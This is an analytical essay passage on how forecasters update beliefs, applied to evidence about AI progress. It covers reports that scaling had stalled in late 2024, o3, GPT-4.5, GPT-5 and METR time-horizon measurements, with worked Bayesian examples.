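People can also update unevenly because they misjudge the strength of the evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people respond too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. They propose that people can usually tell which way evidence points but are unsure how much it should change their beliefs, so they treat it as closer to moderate strength than it is.

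Under her original likelihoods, the forecaster who gives fast AI progress a 25% chance multiplies her odds by 8 after a large jump, divides them by 1.2 after an on-trend result, and divides them by 3.5 after a below-trend result. If she thinks of 2 as a typical strength and judges each piece of evidence to be halfway between its true strength and 2 on a ratio scale, she treats a strength of 8 as √(8 × 2) = 4.

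| Result | True strength | Strength as she judges it | Correct estimate | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large jump | 8 for | 4 for | 73% | 57% |
| On trend | 1.2 against | 1.5 against | 22% | 18% |
| Below trend | 3.5 against | 2.6 against | 9% | 11% |

Her later estimate, weighted by the probability of each result, averages 21% instead of 25%. She would look to an outsider like a sceptic who refuses to be impressed, although she has no preference about the outcome.

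The same mistake can make a forecaster look like an enthusiast. Suppose another forecaster starts at 75% and the table is reversed, so that ordinary releases are weak evidence for fast progress and a rare, severe failure is strong evidence against it. He will overweight the ordinary releases and underweight the failure, and his estimate will drift up to 79% on average. His record would look much like that of someone who ignores bad news because he dislikes it. An outsider should therefore check whether the disappointments were also the rarer and stronger evidence before attributing such a record to wishful thinking.

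### Ambiguous evidence

In the experiments with dice and urns, everyone knew how reliable the evidence was. When people have to judge its reliability themselves, their existing opinions can affect their judgment. The classic study is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not.

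One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with different laws. The experimenters swapped the results between the two methods, so each method supported deterrence for half the students. Students on both sides still found the study that agreed with them more convincing. After reading the same mixed evidence, both sides also said they held their original views more strongly.

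Some of this is reasonable. A woman with good grounds for thinking that the death penalty deters murder should suspect a study that finds otherwise, just as she would suspect a thermometer that showed freezing temperatures in July. But reading both studies should not make her more confident. If she thought beforehand that they were equally reliable, and equally likely to err in either direction, the likelihood ratios of their opposite results cancel exactly. She may trust one study less than the other afterwards, but her belief about the death penalty should be where it started. The students used their opinions to judge the evidence and then counted that judgement as further support for their opinions. However, Lord, Ross and Lepper relied on the students' own accounts of how their views had changed, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of their views before and after.

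A study of climate forecasts is closer to the situation of people who follow AI. The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change* summarises work by Cass Sunstein and colleagues, who told people that average temperatures were likely to rise by more or by less than scientists had thought. People who strongly believed in man-made climate change and favoured an international agreement changed their beliefs far more when the news was worse than expected. People at the other end of the debate responded more when it was better than expected. The believers presumably did not want a hotter planet, so a preference for pleasant news cannot explain why they moved further towards the conclusion that fitted what they already thought.

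### Which AI results count as good news

None of these experiments used news or forecasts about AI, and it isn't obvious whether an AI release counts as good or bad news. A large jump in capability may please an investor, make a translator worry about her job, and alarm someone who expects advanced AI to escape human control. A researcher who has publicly predicted rapid and dangerous progress may be both frightened by a powerful new model and glad to have been right.

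That researcher's reaction would help to distinguish between the explanations. If people discount whatever they dislike, she should respond more to disappointing releases, because slower progress would be a relief. If they favour evidence that fits their opinions, she should respond more to impressive releases, as the climate believers did to worse forecasts. If their only error is to misjudge the strength of evidence, her hopes and opinions should not affect how she responds to results of equal strength.

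Her reputation may matter too. If she has published a forecast, she is partly learning about her own judgement when the result comes in, so her position is more like that of the students waiting for their IQ scores than that of the people drawing balls from an urn. Even then, the laboratory results conflict on which kind of news she would favour. To find out, an experimenter would need to ask observers before a release which result they hoped for and which they expected, then compare their forecasts before and after.

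## The late-2024 reports that scaling had stalled

In November 2024, three news organisations reported that leading AI companies were getting smaller gains from their largest new models than they had hoped. Most of the evidence came from unnamed employees, and nobody outside the companies could test the models they described. Many readers concluded that AI progress was stalling. Five weeks after the last report, OpenAI announced o3, which did far better than earlier models on several hard tests.

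The reports mattered because companies had planned around scaling laws. These laws, which OpenAI researchers described in 2020, are regular patterns in how much better a language model gets at predicting text as its developers increase its size, training data and computing power. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary of the November reports, notes that the best-known studies had tested models of no more than 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and offered no theory to explain the pattern. Nobody could be sure that it would hold for much larger models.

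Scaling laws already include diminishing returns. If a tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's errors by a tenth, cutting them by another tenth requires another tenfold increase. But the gains reported in November 2024 seemed smaller than companies had expected, even after allowing for these diminishing returns.

### What the reporters wrote, and on whose word

The Information published the first of these reports, by Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati, which TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) summarised on 9 November. Its main example was Orion, OpenAI's next flagship model. According to the excerpts in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May that Orion would probably be significantly better than the company's last flagship. Some employees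 who had used or tested Orion said it improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One said it was better at language but might be no better at coding.

Other outlets relayed further details from this reporting. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* says that OpenAI researchers partly blamed a shortage of good training data. The company had trained Orion partly on text from its own older models, and an employee warned that this could make Orion resemble them. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* adds, again according to unnamed staff, that Orion had already matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. If so, the early results may have raised hopes that the finished model did not meet.

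In a separate story for The Information, Jon Victor wrote that Google was struggling to improve its Gemini models as fast as it had the year before, citing one employee who had worked on them.

Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, a Reuters story first published on 11 November, cited a named source, Ilya Sutskever. He had co-founded OpenAI and was an early champion of scaling, but had left that year to start a rival company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In their paraphrase, Sutskever said that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. In the remarks they quote, he calls the 2010s the age of scaling and adds, "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

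Three unnamed sources also told Hu and Tong about delays and disappointing results at companies trying to surpass GPT-4. Some of the problems Hu and Tong described, such as hardware failures and power shortages, can spoil or delay a training run even if the returns to scaling haven't fallen.

A Bloomberg story of 13 November, republished by TechCentral, described problems with new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two people said that OpenAI's Orion had not performed as well as the company wanted and did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training. They thought it was a smaller advance than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. OpenAI had completed Orion's initial training in September but was still working on the later stages. Three people said that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Two described difficulties with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus,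 and one of them said that it beat the older version by less than its size and cost warranted.

Agreement between the stories is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reporters may have spoken to some of the same people. Suppose one employee's account would triple the odds that Orion had disappointed OpenAI. Independent accounts from two employees would multiply the odds by nine, but two stories based on the same employee's account would only triple them. Bloomberg's sources on Google and Anthropic therefore added more evidence than its sources on Orion, whose troubles The Information had already reported.

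Some retellings went further than the original reports. Futurism attributed a claim about OpenAI's recent tests to Sutskever, but he no longer worked there, and Hu and Tong had reported only a general remark from him. Sparks (2024) wrote in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* that the era of explosive AI growth might be ending. Gary Marcus, in *CONFIRMED*, treated the news as proof of what he had argued since writing in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and he expected a financial collapse to follow.

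### Three hypotheses in one headline

Headlines about AI hitting a wall treated three hypotheses as one. The first is that returns to pre-training were falling, so that larger runs brought smaller gains than the earlier pattern predicted. The second is that a single training run, Orion's, had gone badly by OpenAI's own standards. The third, and broadest, is that AI progress as a whole was slowing.

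Each can be true without the others. A training run can go badly because engineers chose poor data, even when returns to pre-training are still good. Those returns can fall while progress continues, if companies find other ways to improve their models.

Suppose that before November an observer thought there was a 40% chance that returns to pre-training were falling and a 40% chance of a bad run at OpenAI. She put the chance of a general slowdown at 35% if returns were falling and 15% if they were not, so her overall chance of a slowdown was 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 15% = 23%. The likelihoods below are illustrative.

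| Hypothesis | Her estimate before | Probability of the reports if true | Probability of the reports if false | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to pre-training were falling | 40% | 48% | 8% | 6 | 80% |
| Orion's training run had gone badly | 40% | 54% | 4% | 13.5 | 90% |
| AI progress as a whole was slowing | 23% | 32% | 22% | 1.5 | 31% |

The reports doubled her estimate for falling returns and more than doubled it for a bad run. They added only 8 percentage points to her estimate for a general slowdown, because they were evidence about overall progress only through what they implied about pre-training. Her new estimate for a slowdown is 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 15% = 31%, and the likelihoods in the bottom row follow from that.

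How much the reports change her estimate depends mainly on how much she thinks overall progress relies on pre-training. Someone who put the chance of a slowdown at 90% if returns to pre-training were falling and 10% if they were not would have gone from 42% to 74% after the same reports. But there was already a good reason to reject the 90% and 10% estimates, because in September 2024 OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a reasoning model that improved on its predecessors by spending more time on each answer.

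The table's 8% chance of such reports when returns are healthy may also be too low, because employees may complain about a new model even then. *AI 90 The Wall*, a newsletter from that week, quotes a social media user who felt he had read the same story every six months, and that the next models had changed everyone's mind each time. If the observer raised the 8% to 24%, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and her estimate of the probability that returns were falling would rise only to 57%.

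News from Google and Anthropic helps to distinguish falling returns to scaling from an engineering mistake at OpenAI, because a shortage of good training text would affect all three companies, while a mistake would normally affect only one.

Overall, the observer gave the reports a 24% chance of appearing. If the autumn had passed without them, then by the same figures she should have lowered her estimate for falling returns from 40% to 27%, and her estimate for a general slowdown from 23% to about 20%.

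### Replies and interests

Altman responded to the reports on 14 November by posting "there is no wall" (O'Toole, 2024, *AI Quotation of the Year*). He did not dispute anything specific about Orion, and OpenAI had declined to comment to both Reuters and Bloomberg. The head of a company that needs investors would probably have posted this whether or not pre-training was in trouble, so the post is almost no evidence either way.

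Will Depue, who worked at OpenAI, joked that the only wall was "evaluation saturation", meaning that the tests had become too easy to show models' progress. This was partly true of older tests. But Epoch AI had just introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and the best models were solving less than 2% of them, so a better model could still have scored much higher.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a more careful answer in a podcast interview. He said scaling laws were observed patterns, not laws of the universe, and that he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain. He also said a shortage of data could derail progress. Platformer points out that Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time, which gave him a reason to sound confident. It also argues that many people at the company worry about the dangers of AI and would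 have welcomed a slowdown, so they had less reason to hide one.

Other OpenAI staff argued that companies now had a second way to scale, which was to use more computing power when a model answers a question rather than when it is trained. The model might generate several possible solutions, evaluate them and continue with the best. Noam Brown, a researcher who helped create o1, called this a new dimension for scaling. He told a conference that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this result was only weak evidence about language models, and o1's early scores were better evidence.

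Marketing AI Institute reproduces a post on the same theme, whose author insists that training larger models for longer still works too. It also quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every. He called The Information's headline technically correct but thought it gave casual readers the opposite impression to the one he was getting from AI researchers. Efrati, one of the reporters on that story, seems to have agreed that the news had limited significance. *AI 90 The Wall* quotes him as saying that "The sky isn't falling" and that the future lay in combining language models with reasoning.

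Sutskever had something to gain from his remark, because SSI was working on an alternative to scaling up pre-training and had much less money than its rivals. Strange Loop Canon's *Is AI hitting a wall* suggests that, as a competitor to OpenAI, he may have wanted to play down the advantage of having more computing power. But he was also admitting a limit to scaling, the idea he was famous for believing in. His remark deserves some weight, but less than it would from someone with nothing to gain.

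The motives of the unnamed employees are harder to judge. They may have been frustrated with their managers, or they may have wanted to explain why their companies were moving towards reasoning models.

Some observers at the time distinguished a stall in scaling from a stall in AI progress overall. *AI 90 The Wall* guesses that scaling alone was stalling while progress remained rapid. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, reaches a similar view but adds that relying on new methods makes the future pace of AI more uncertain. Anyone who accepted this should have widened their range of forecasts in both directions, even if their average forecast barely moved.

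### The announcement of o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. The scores below come from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) and Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*.

| Test | Type of task | o3 | Earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very difficult mathematics | 25.2% | About 2% (previous best) |
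| ARC-AGI-1 | Unfamiliar puzzles that most people find easy | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computing power | 5% (GPT-4o) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 71.7% | 48.9% (o1) |

The FrontierMath and software scores came from OpenAI, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, tested the model on its puzzles. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet, who created the puzzles, called the results a surprising and important jump in capability.

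He also gave reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The higher score took 172 times as much computing power as the lower one. It cost an estimated $4,560 per puzzle, while paying a person to solve one costs about $5.

The public also could not use the model that earned these scores. In April 2025, OpenAI released a different o3 that used less computing power for each answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored below 3% at both settings. Anyone who had raised their estimate of AI progress as if the December scores described a product should have lowered it somewhat in April, though even 41% on ARC-AGI-1 was far above GPT-4o's 5%.

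The December results were strong evidence against a general slowdown. Suppose the observer thought such results had a 10% chance if AI progress was slowing and a 30% chance if it was not. Her probability of a slowdown would fall from 31% to 13%, below the 23% she had held before the November reports.

Later measurements also suggest that progress had not stalled. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. That gain is equivalent to about four doublings of METR's time horizon. Part of it came before the November reports, since o1's preview was already out. But METR also found that the time horizon has doubled faster since 2024 than before, which is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown.

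### Whether larger pre-training runs still pay

The reporters may still have been right about pre-training, despite the success of o3. Chollet thought the result supported them. He wrote that no amount of extra computing power would have brought GPT-4 to these scores, and that further progress would depend on new ideas. He had long doubted that larger language models would be enough, so he was inclined to read the result this way. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, and outsiders could not tell whether a better pre-trained model had contributed to its gains.

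The evidence from 2025 and 2026 has the same problem. The rising scores on the Epoch index and the longer time horizons come from finished models, which combine pre-training with everything that comes after it. To find the return to pre-training, a researcher would need to compare models that had the same later training but pre-training runs of different sizes. Companies seldom publish enough for outsiders to do this.

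In February 2025, Marcus argued in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* that the clearest evidence of a stall was the absence of GPT-5, which OpenAI had the money and every reason to build. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 six months later does not refute him, because GPT-5 could reason at length before answering and so did not owe its success to pre-training alone.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* claimed that large-scale reinforcement learning showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pre-training. Such a trend gives companies a reason to move money away from pre-training even if larger runs still help. If a million dollars buys a gain of two points from reinforcement learning and one point from pre-training, a company should spend the next million on reinforcement learning, even though pre-training still works. A shift in spending is therefore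 weak evidence that pre-training has plateaued.

The two kinds of training may also strengthen each other. Hu and Tong explain that OpenAI made o1 by adding another round of training to an existing GPT-4-type model, and that it planned to do the same with larger models. Some of the benefit of a larger pre-training run might appear only after this extra round, so employees who tested Orion in the autumn of 2024 could have missed it.

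"Plateaued" was therefore too strong a word for the evidence. The people who were disappointed with Orion and Claude 3.5 Opus still said both models beat their predecessors. They complained that the gains were too small for the cost. That complaint has held up well for Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, keeping the name GPT-5 for a later system. The report about Gemini is harder to check, because only Google knows what it had expected. An experimental Gemini model topped a closely watched public ranking the day after Bloomberg's story, but it could have done so and still fallen short of Google's expectations.

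## GPT-4.5: a release whose weakness had been reported in advance

OpenAI released Orion, the model that had disappointed some of its own staff, as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Two weeks earlier, Altman had called GPT-4.5 "the model we called Orion internally" in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces. Few people expected a triumph by then, and eWeek mentioned rumours before the launch that Orion was late and a smaller advance than people had anticipated. Anyone who had already lowered their estimate in November therefore had little reason to lower it much further in February.

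### Size, price and presentation

OpenAI did not publish the model's size. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI (2025) called GPT-4.5 its largest language model and said it improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x", which is different from how much computing power the training took. The usual figure for that, ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, comes from Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company and tried the model before launch. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes his notes. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, an article in a newsletter on AI research, bases the same figure on a guess that OpenAI used five times as many parameters and twice as much data.

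GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $150 per million output tokens, which was 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. Interconnects points out that the original GPT-4 had also been expensive, at $30 and $60 for the standard version and twice as much for the version that handled longer documents.

OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 modestly. Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", and the company emphasised its broad knowledge and natural conversation. The system card stated that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". OpenAI deleted that line within hours, according to Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*. Companies seldom play down their own products, so this modesty was more informative than praise would have been. But OpenAI also had good reason to lower expectations, because outsiders were about to test the model.

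### Scores and outside measurements

The announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), compares the model with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | Type of task | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
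| MMMLU | Questions in many languages | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | Freelance programming jobs | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all six tests but o3-mini on only three. When OpenAI asked people to compare answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, they preferred GPT-4.5 between 57% and 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question.

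METR had access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for seven days. According to the system card, METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at around 30 minutes and found that its performance on longer tasks fell between GPT-4o's and o1's. METR ran these tasks with software designed to get the best performance from o1, which may have put GPT-4.5 at a disadvantage.

### Reception

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected dozens of reactions in *On GPT-4.5*. The economist Tyler Cowen was among the most enthusiastic. He thought the model had improved only in its aesthetics, which he considered the hardest thing to improve, and expected it to be amazing once OpenAI combined it with reasoning. Karpathy found everything about 20% better and compared the improvement to that from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, when he had also struggled to find prompts that clearly showed the difference. But when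 he published pairs of answers from GPT-4.5 and an older model, most voters preferred the older model's answer on four of the five prompts.

In *Hot take*, Marcus called the release "mostly a nothing burger" and claimed it proved him right about scaling. Mowshowitz replied that Marcus had posted this on the afternoon of the launch, too early to have an informed opinion. He agreed, though, that the benchmark scores were disappointing and should affect people's expectations.

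Forecaster Eli Lifland said he would lengthen his timelines if his first impression held up, because GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o without being much better, and was worse at coding than Anthropic's cheaper Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, said his median forecast had slipped to 2028, mostly because of a separate argument but partly because pre-training seemed to be slowing down.

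When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it warned that it might not keep such an expensive model in its API, the service through which developers use its models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an analysis of the model's training, recounts that about six weeks later OpenAI announced it would withdraw GPT-4.5. Altman said that people had never before emailed OpenAI so passionately to ask it to keep a model.

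### Counting the leak twice

The observer in the November example raised her probability from 40% to 80% that returns to pre-training were falling. When GPT-4.5 was released and looked weak, she might have treated that weakness as separate evidence. The table gives illustrative probabilities for what she saw.

| Observation | Probability if returns were falling | Probability if they were healthy |
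|---|---|---|
| The November reports | 48% | 8% |
| A weak release, for someone who has not seen the reports | 60% | 15% |
| A weak release, for someone who has seen the reports | 95% | 80% |

The second row has a likelihood ratio of 4. If she applies it to her 80%, her odds go from 4:1 to 16:1, and her probability rises to 94%. That would be double counting, because the employees who complained in the autumn and the public who were unimpressed in February were judging the same model.

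She should use the third row. If returns were healthy and employees still complained, the most likely explanation is that this training run had gone badly, which would also produce a weak release. She should have expected a weak release whether or not returns were healthy, so the likelihood ratio is only 95/80, or about 1.2, and her probability rises to 83%.

A strong release would have affected her much more. Its likelihood ratio would have been 5/20, which would have lowered her probability from 80% to 50%. Before the launch, she should have given a weak release a 92% chance and a strong one 8%, and her possible later estimates balance:

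0.92 × 82.6% + 0.08 × 50% ≈ 80%

Someone who had missed the November reports had reason to react more strongly in February. Starting from 40%, they should have moved to 73% after the weak release, and then to 83% if they later found the old reports, the same as the observer who had read the reports first. So a large update in February was not necessarily an overreaction, since the person making it may have missed the earlier reports.

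The release also added new information. One employee had said in the autumn that Orion might be no better at coding than earlier models, but GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 7 to 9 points on OpenAI's two coding tests. A reader who had believed the employee should have become slightly more optimistic about coding. The price was also new, and Lifland cited it, so he may not have been double-counting evidence. Marcus had less excuse for treating the February release as fresh confirmation, because he had already called the November reports proof that he was right. The release supported what reporters had written about Orion but added little to the case that scaling had failed elsewhere, although Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes it as seeming to support the earlier headlines that scaling was dead.

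### Whether it fell short of its training compute

The available estimates suggest that GPT-4.5 did about as well as expected from its training compute. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, noted that a tenfold increase in compute had usually come with a gain of about 10 percentage points on GPQA, and that GPT-4.5 had beaten GPT-4o by almost twice that. In a larger comparison of models, Epoch AI puts the usual gain from a tenfold increase at around 12 points. At that rate, the 17.8-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 corresponds to a thirtyfold increase in compute.

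This calculation is rough, because OpenAI has not said how much compute it used for GPT-4o. OpenAI also used new methods in GPT-4.5's later training, so pre-training may not account for all of the improvement.

*Pre-training isn't dead* tries to isolate the effect of compute by using eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months of 2024, so it probably had little time to improve its methods between them. The analysis fits a curve relating the models' compute to their benchmark scores and extends it to GPT-4.5, which scores on or above the curve. However, a curve based on Meta's models may not hold for OpenAI's. One reader also commented that post-training has become more effective and perhaps more focused on popular tests, which could hide a weak result from pre-training.

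GPT-4.5 may have been on trend, but it still felt like a letdown. *Pre-training isn't dead* attributes this mainly to the many models OpenAI had released since GPT-4. Few people still used the original GPT-4, so users compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, which already had nearly two years of improvements in other parts of training. Interconnects suspects that the latest GPT-4o was even trained on GPT-4.5's answers before GPT-4.5 was released. If so, the gap between the two models understates what the larger training run achieved.

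### A model without reasoning training

Many people also compared GPT-4.5 with reasoning models, which made it look worse. It solved 36.7% of the AIME problems, about four times GPT-4o's 9.3%, but the much cheaper o3-mini solved 87.3%. o3-mini's lead is strong evidence that reasoning training is valuable, but it is little evidence about the value of a larger pre-training run. A fair comparison would give GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o the same reasoning training. GPT-4o's score was a poor predictor of how well models would do at mathematics after such training, and GPT-4.5's score may be just as poor a predictor.

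There was some reason to expect the larger model to benefit more from reinforcement learning. Interconnects cites research by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its R1 reasoning model, and later work by others, which found that reinforcement learning works better on larger models. OpenAI predicted that models like GPT-4.5 would be a stronger foundation for reasoning, though it was promoting the model at the time. Neither the research nor the prediction is a measurement of GPT-4.5 itself.

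### The case for diminishing returns

Sceptics can reply that these explanations excuse a failure that OpenAI recognised. Two former employees told Kahn that the company had meant Orion to be GPT-5 but settled for a lesser name because the model never showed a large improvement across the board. OpenAI knew how much it had spent and what it had expected to get, so its disappointment is better evidence than a curve that outsiders drew through another company's models.

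The gains were also small for users. After roughly ten times as much pre-training as GPT-4, the model lost to GPT-4o in about four comparisons out of ten. It was slow too, taking 112 seconds to draw a pelican for Willison. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported on launch day that pre-training had begun to offer diminishing returns, and Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, later called the model a nail in the coffin for scaling laws. Mowshowitz and Marcus both thought that Grok 3, for which Elon Musk's company xAI had used an enormous amount of compute, was also weaker than its scale should have made it, which a mistake at OpenAI could not explain.

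The sceptics' best argument is that if GPT-4.5 was such a good foundation, OpenAI should have added reasoning training and sold the result. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives rough figures of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training and $2 million for its later training. On those figures, adding a few million dollars of reasoning training looks like an obvious bargain, yet OpenAI built GPT-5 with less training compute and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API.

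Epoch AI replies that the final training run is only part of the cost. Developers need many experiments to make reasoning training work, and each takes longer and uses more compute on a larger model. OpenAI had strong competitors and could not wait. This plausibly explains the decision, but it also supports part of the sceptics' case, because a large model that is slow to improve and expensive to run is worth less to its developer.

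Both sides can accept the same measurements, because a model can be exactly on trend and still be poor value, since scaling laws already include diminishing returns. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train, another 12 points on GPQA would cost around $2 billion by the same method. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques could match GPT-4.5's overall performance with only $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, concluded that pre-training was not the best use of compute in 2025, but that it would become worthwhile again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. GPT-4.5 is good evidence for his first claim but much weaker evidence of a general slowdown, since larger runs looked like poor value mainly because companies had found a cheaper way to improve their models.

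## GPT-5: expectations, measurements and reception

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. The name covered a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and software in ChatGPT chose between them. Within weeks, several large publications asked whether AI progress had stalled. At least one person had published a numerical forecast precise enough to check.

### A forecast from July 2025

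In *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt forecast GPT-5's time horizon. o3 had a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, and horizons had recently been doubling every four months. He expected GPT-5 about four months after o3, so the trend implied 3 hours. He lowered this to a median of 2.75 hours, partly because of early reports about GPT-5 and weak results from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

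Greenblatt also said which results would change his mind. A horizon above 6 hours, two doublings beyond o3, would mean that progress in 2025 had been relatively fast and possibly very fast. He thought this plausible but unlikely. A result below the trend would be a fairly strong reason to doubt that companies could make fast progress by quickly scaling up reinforcement learning on software tasks that a model carries out by itself.

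He originally wrote 3.5 and 8 hours because he mistakenly thought o3's horizon was 2 hours, and he then corrected both figures. The gain he predicted barely changed, from 1.75 to 1.83 times o3's horizon.

METR first measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026, it published results for both models on its larger set of tasks.

| | o3 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
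| Greenblatt's forecast | 90 minutes | 165 minutes | 1.8 times |
| First task suite | 94 minutes | 138 minutes | 1.5 times |
| January 2026 suite | 121 minutes | 214 minutes | 1.8 times |

GPT-5's 214 minutes does not mean that it beat Greenblatt's forecast of 165, because he was predicting a result on the first suite and o3's horizon also rose when the tasks changed. Comparing the gains is fairer. GPT-5 fell clearly short of the forecast gain on the first suite and almost matched it on the second.

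The choice of suite also affects which trend GPT-5 seems to follow. OpenAI released it 113 days after o3. A 1.47-fold increase in that period means a doubling every 204 days, close to the old seven-month trend. A 1.77-fold increase means a doubling every 137 days, much closer to the four-month trend that Greenblatt used.

But the newer suite also makes the trend steeper. METR found that horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024 on the first suite and every 89 days on the second. At those rates, GPT-5, released 113 days after o3, should have had a horizon 2.1 times as long as o3's on the first suite and 2.4 times as long on the second. Its actual horizon was 28% shorter than that on the first suite and 27% shorter on the second. This suggests that GPT-5 was a smaller step than usual on both suites, or that o3 had been an unusually large one. Nobody could have made this comparison in July,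 since the trends include models that came out later.

All these figures are uncertain. On the first suite, METR's intervals ran from 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5 and from 48 to 165 for o3. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, often by a factor of two in either direction. Some of these errors affect both models and cancel out in the comparison, but many do not, since GPT-5's gain over o3 changed from 1.5 times on the first suite to 1.8 on the newer one. METR published the January figures before it corrected its statistical mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If GPT-5 lost the full 20% and o3 lost nothing, the gain on the newer suite would drop to 1.4 times, though the mistake probably mattered most for models stronger than GPT-5.

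One reader replied to Greenblatt that GPT-5 would have had a time horizon of 2 hours 41 minutes, almost exactly his median forecast, without the failures caused by faults in the test. However, a fair comparison with o3 would require the same correction to o3's result. Greenblatt had warned in advance that a 2-hour horizon is hard to distinguish from a 3-hour one, so observers would notice a large leap more easily than a small shortfall.

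### The leap that did not happen

The gap between 138 and 165 minutes is therefore weak evidence about the pace of AI, and the absence of a 6-hour horizon is stronger evidence. Suppose that in July a forecaster gave a 15% chance to very fast progress from scaled-up reinforcement learning. She thought a horizon above 6 hours had a 40% chance if progress was that fast and a 1% chance if it wasn't. Such a horizon would have raised her estimate to 88%, and its absence should have lowered it to just under 10%. The result was so far below 6 hours on both suites that the choice of suite hardly affects this conclusion.

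Some people who defended GPT-5 still came to see very fast AI progress as less likely. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, called the model a solid step on the trend line but thought it made arguments for an exponential takeoff in ability much harder to defend. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, wrote that GPT-5 was right on track on METR's graph. He still advised people to treat the fastest scenarios as considerably less likely, but complained that many were overreacting.

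In *GPT-5*, Peter Wildeford, a leading forecaster, argues that the release ruled out very rapid progress from scaling up reinforcement learning, because GPT-5 should have been a large improvement if such progress were possible. "Ruled out" is too strong, since OpenAI may have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run, which would make a large improvement less likely even if the technique works. A few lines later, he says only that the result weighs strongly against the idea.

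Wildeford also reports that his model predicted a horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR's first result was below his central estimate but well inside that range. He published these figures after the result, which makes them weaker evidence than Greenblatt's. Wildeford concluded that AI was moving exactly as fast as he had thought. A reader pointed out that even a result on trend should narrow a forecaster's range. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive usually have a long tail of late dates, which makes the average later than the median. If the range narrows around the same average, the median moves later.

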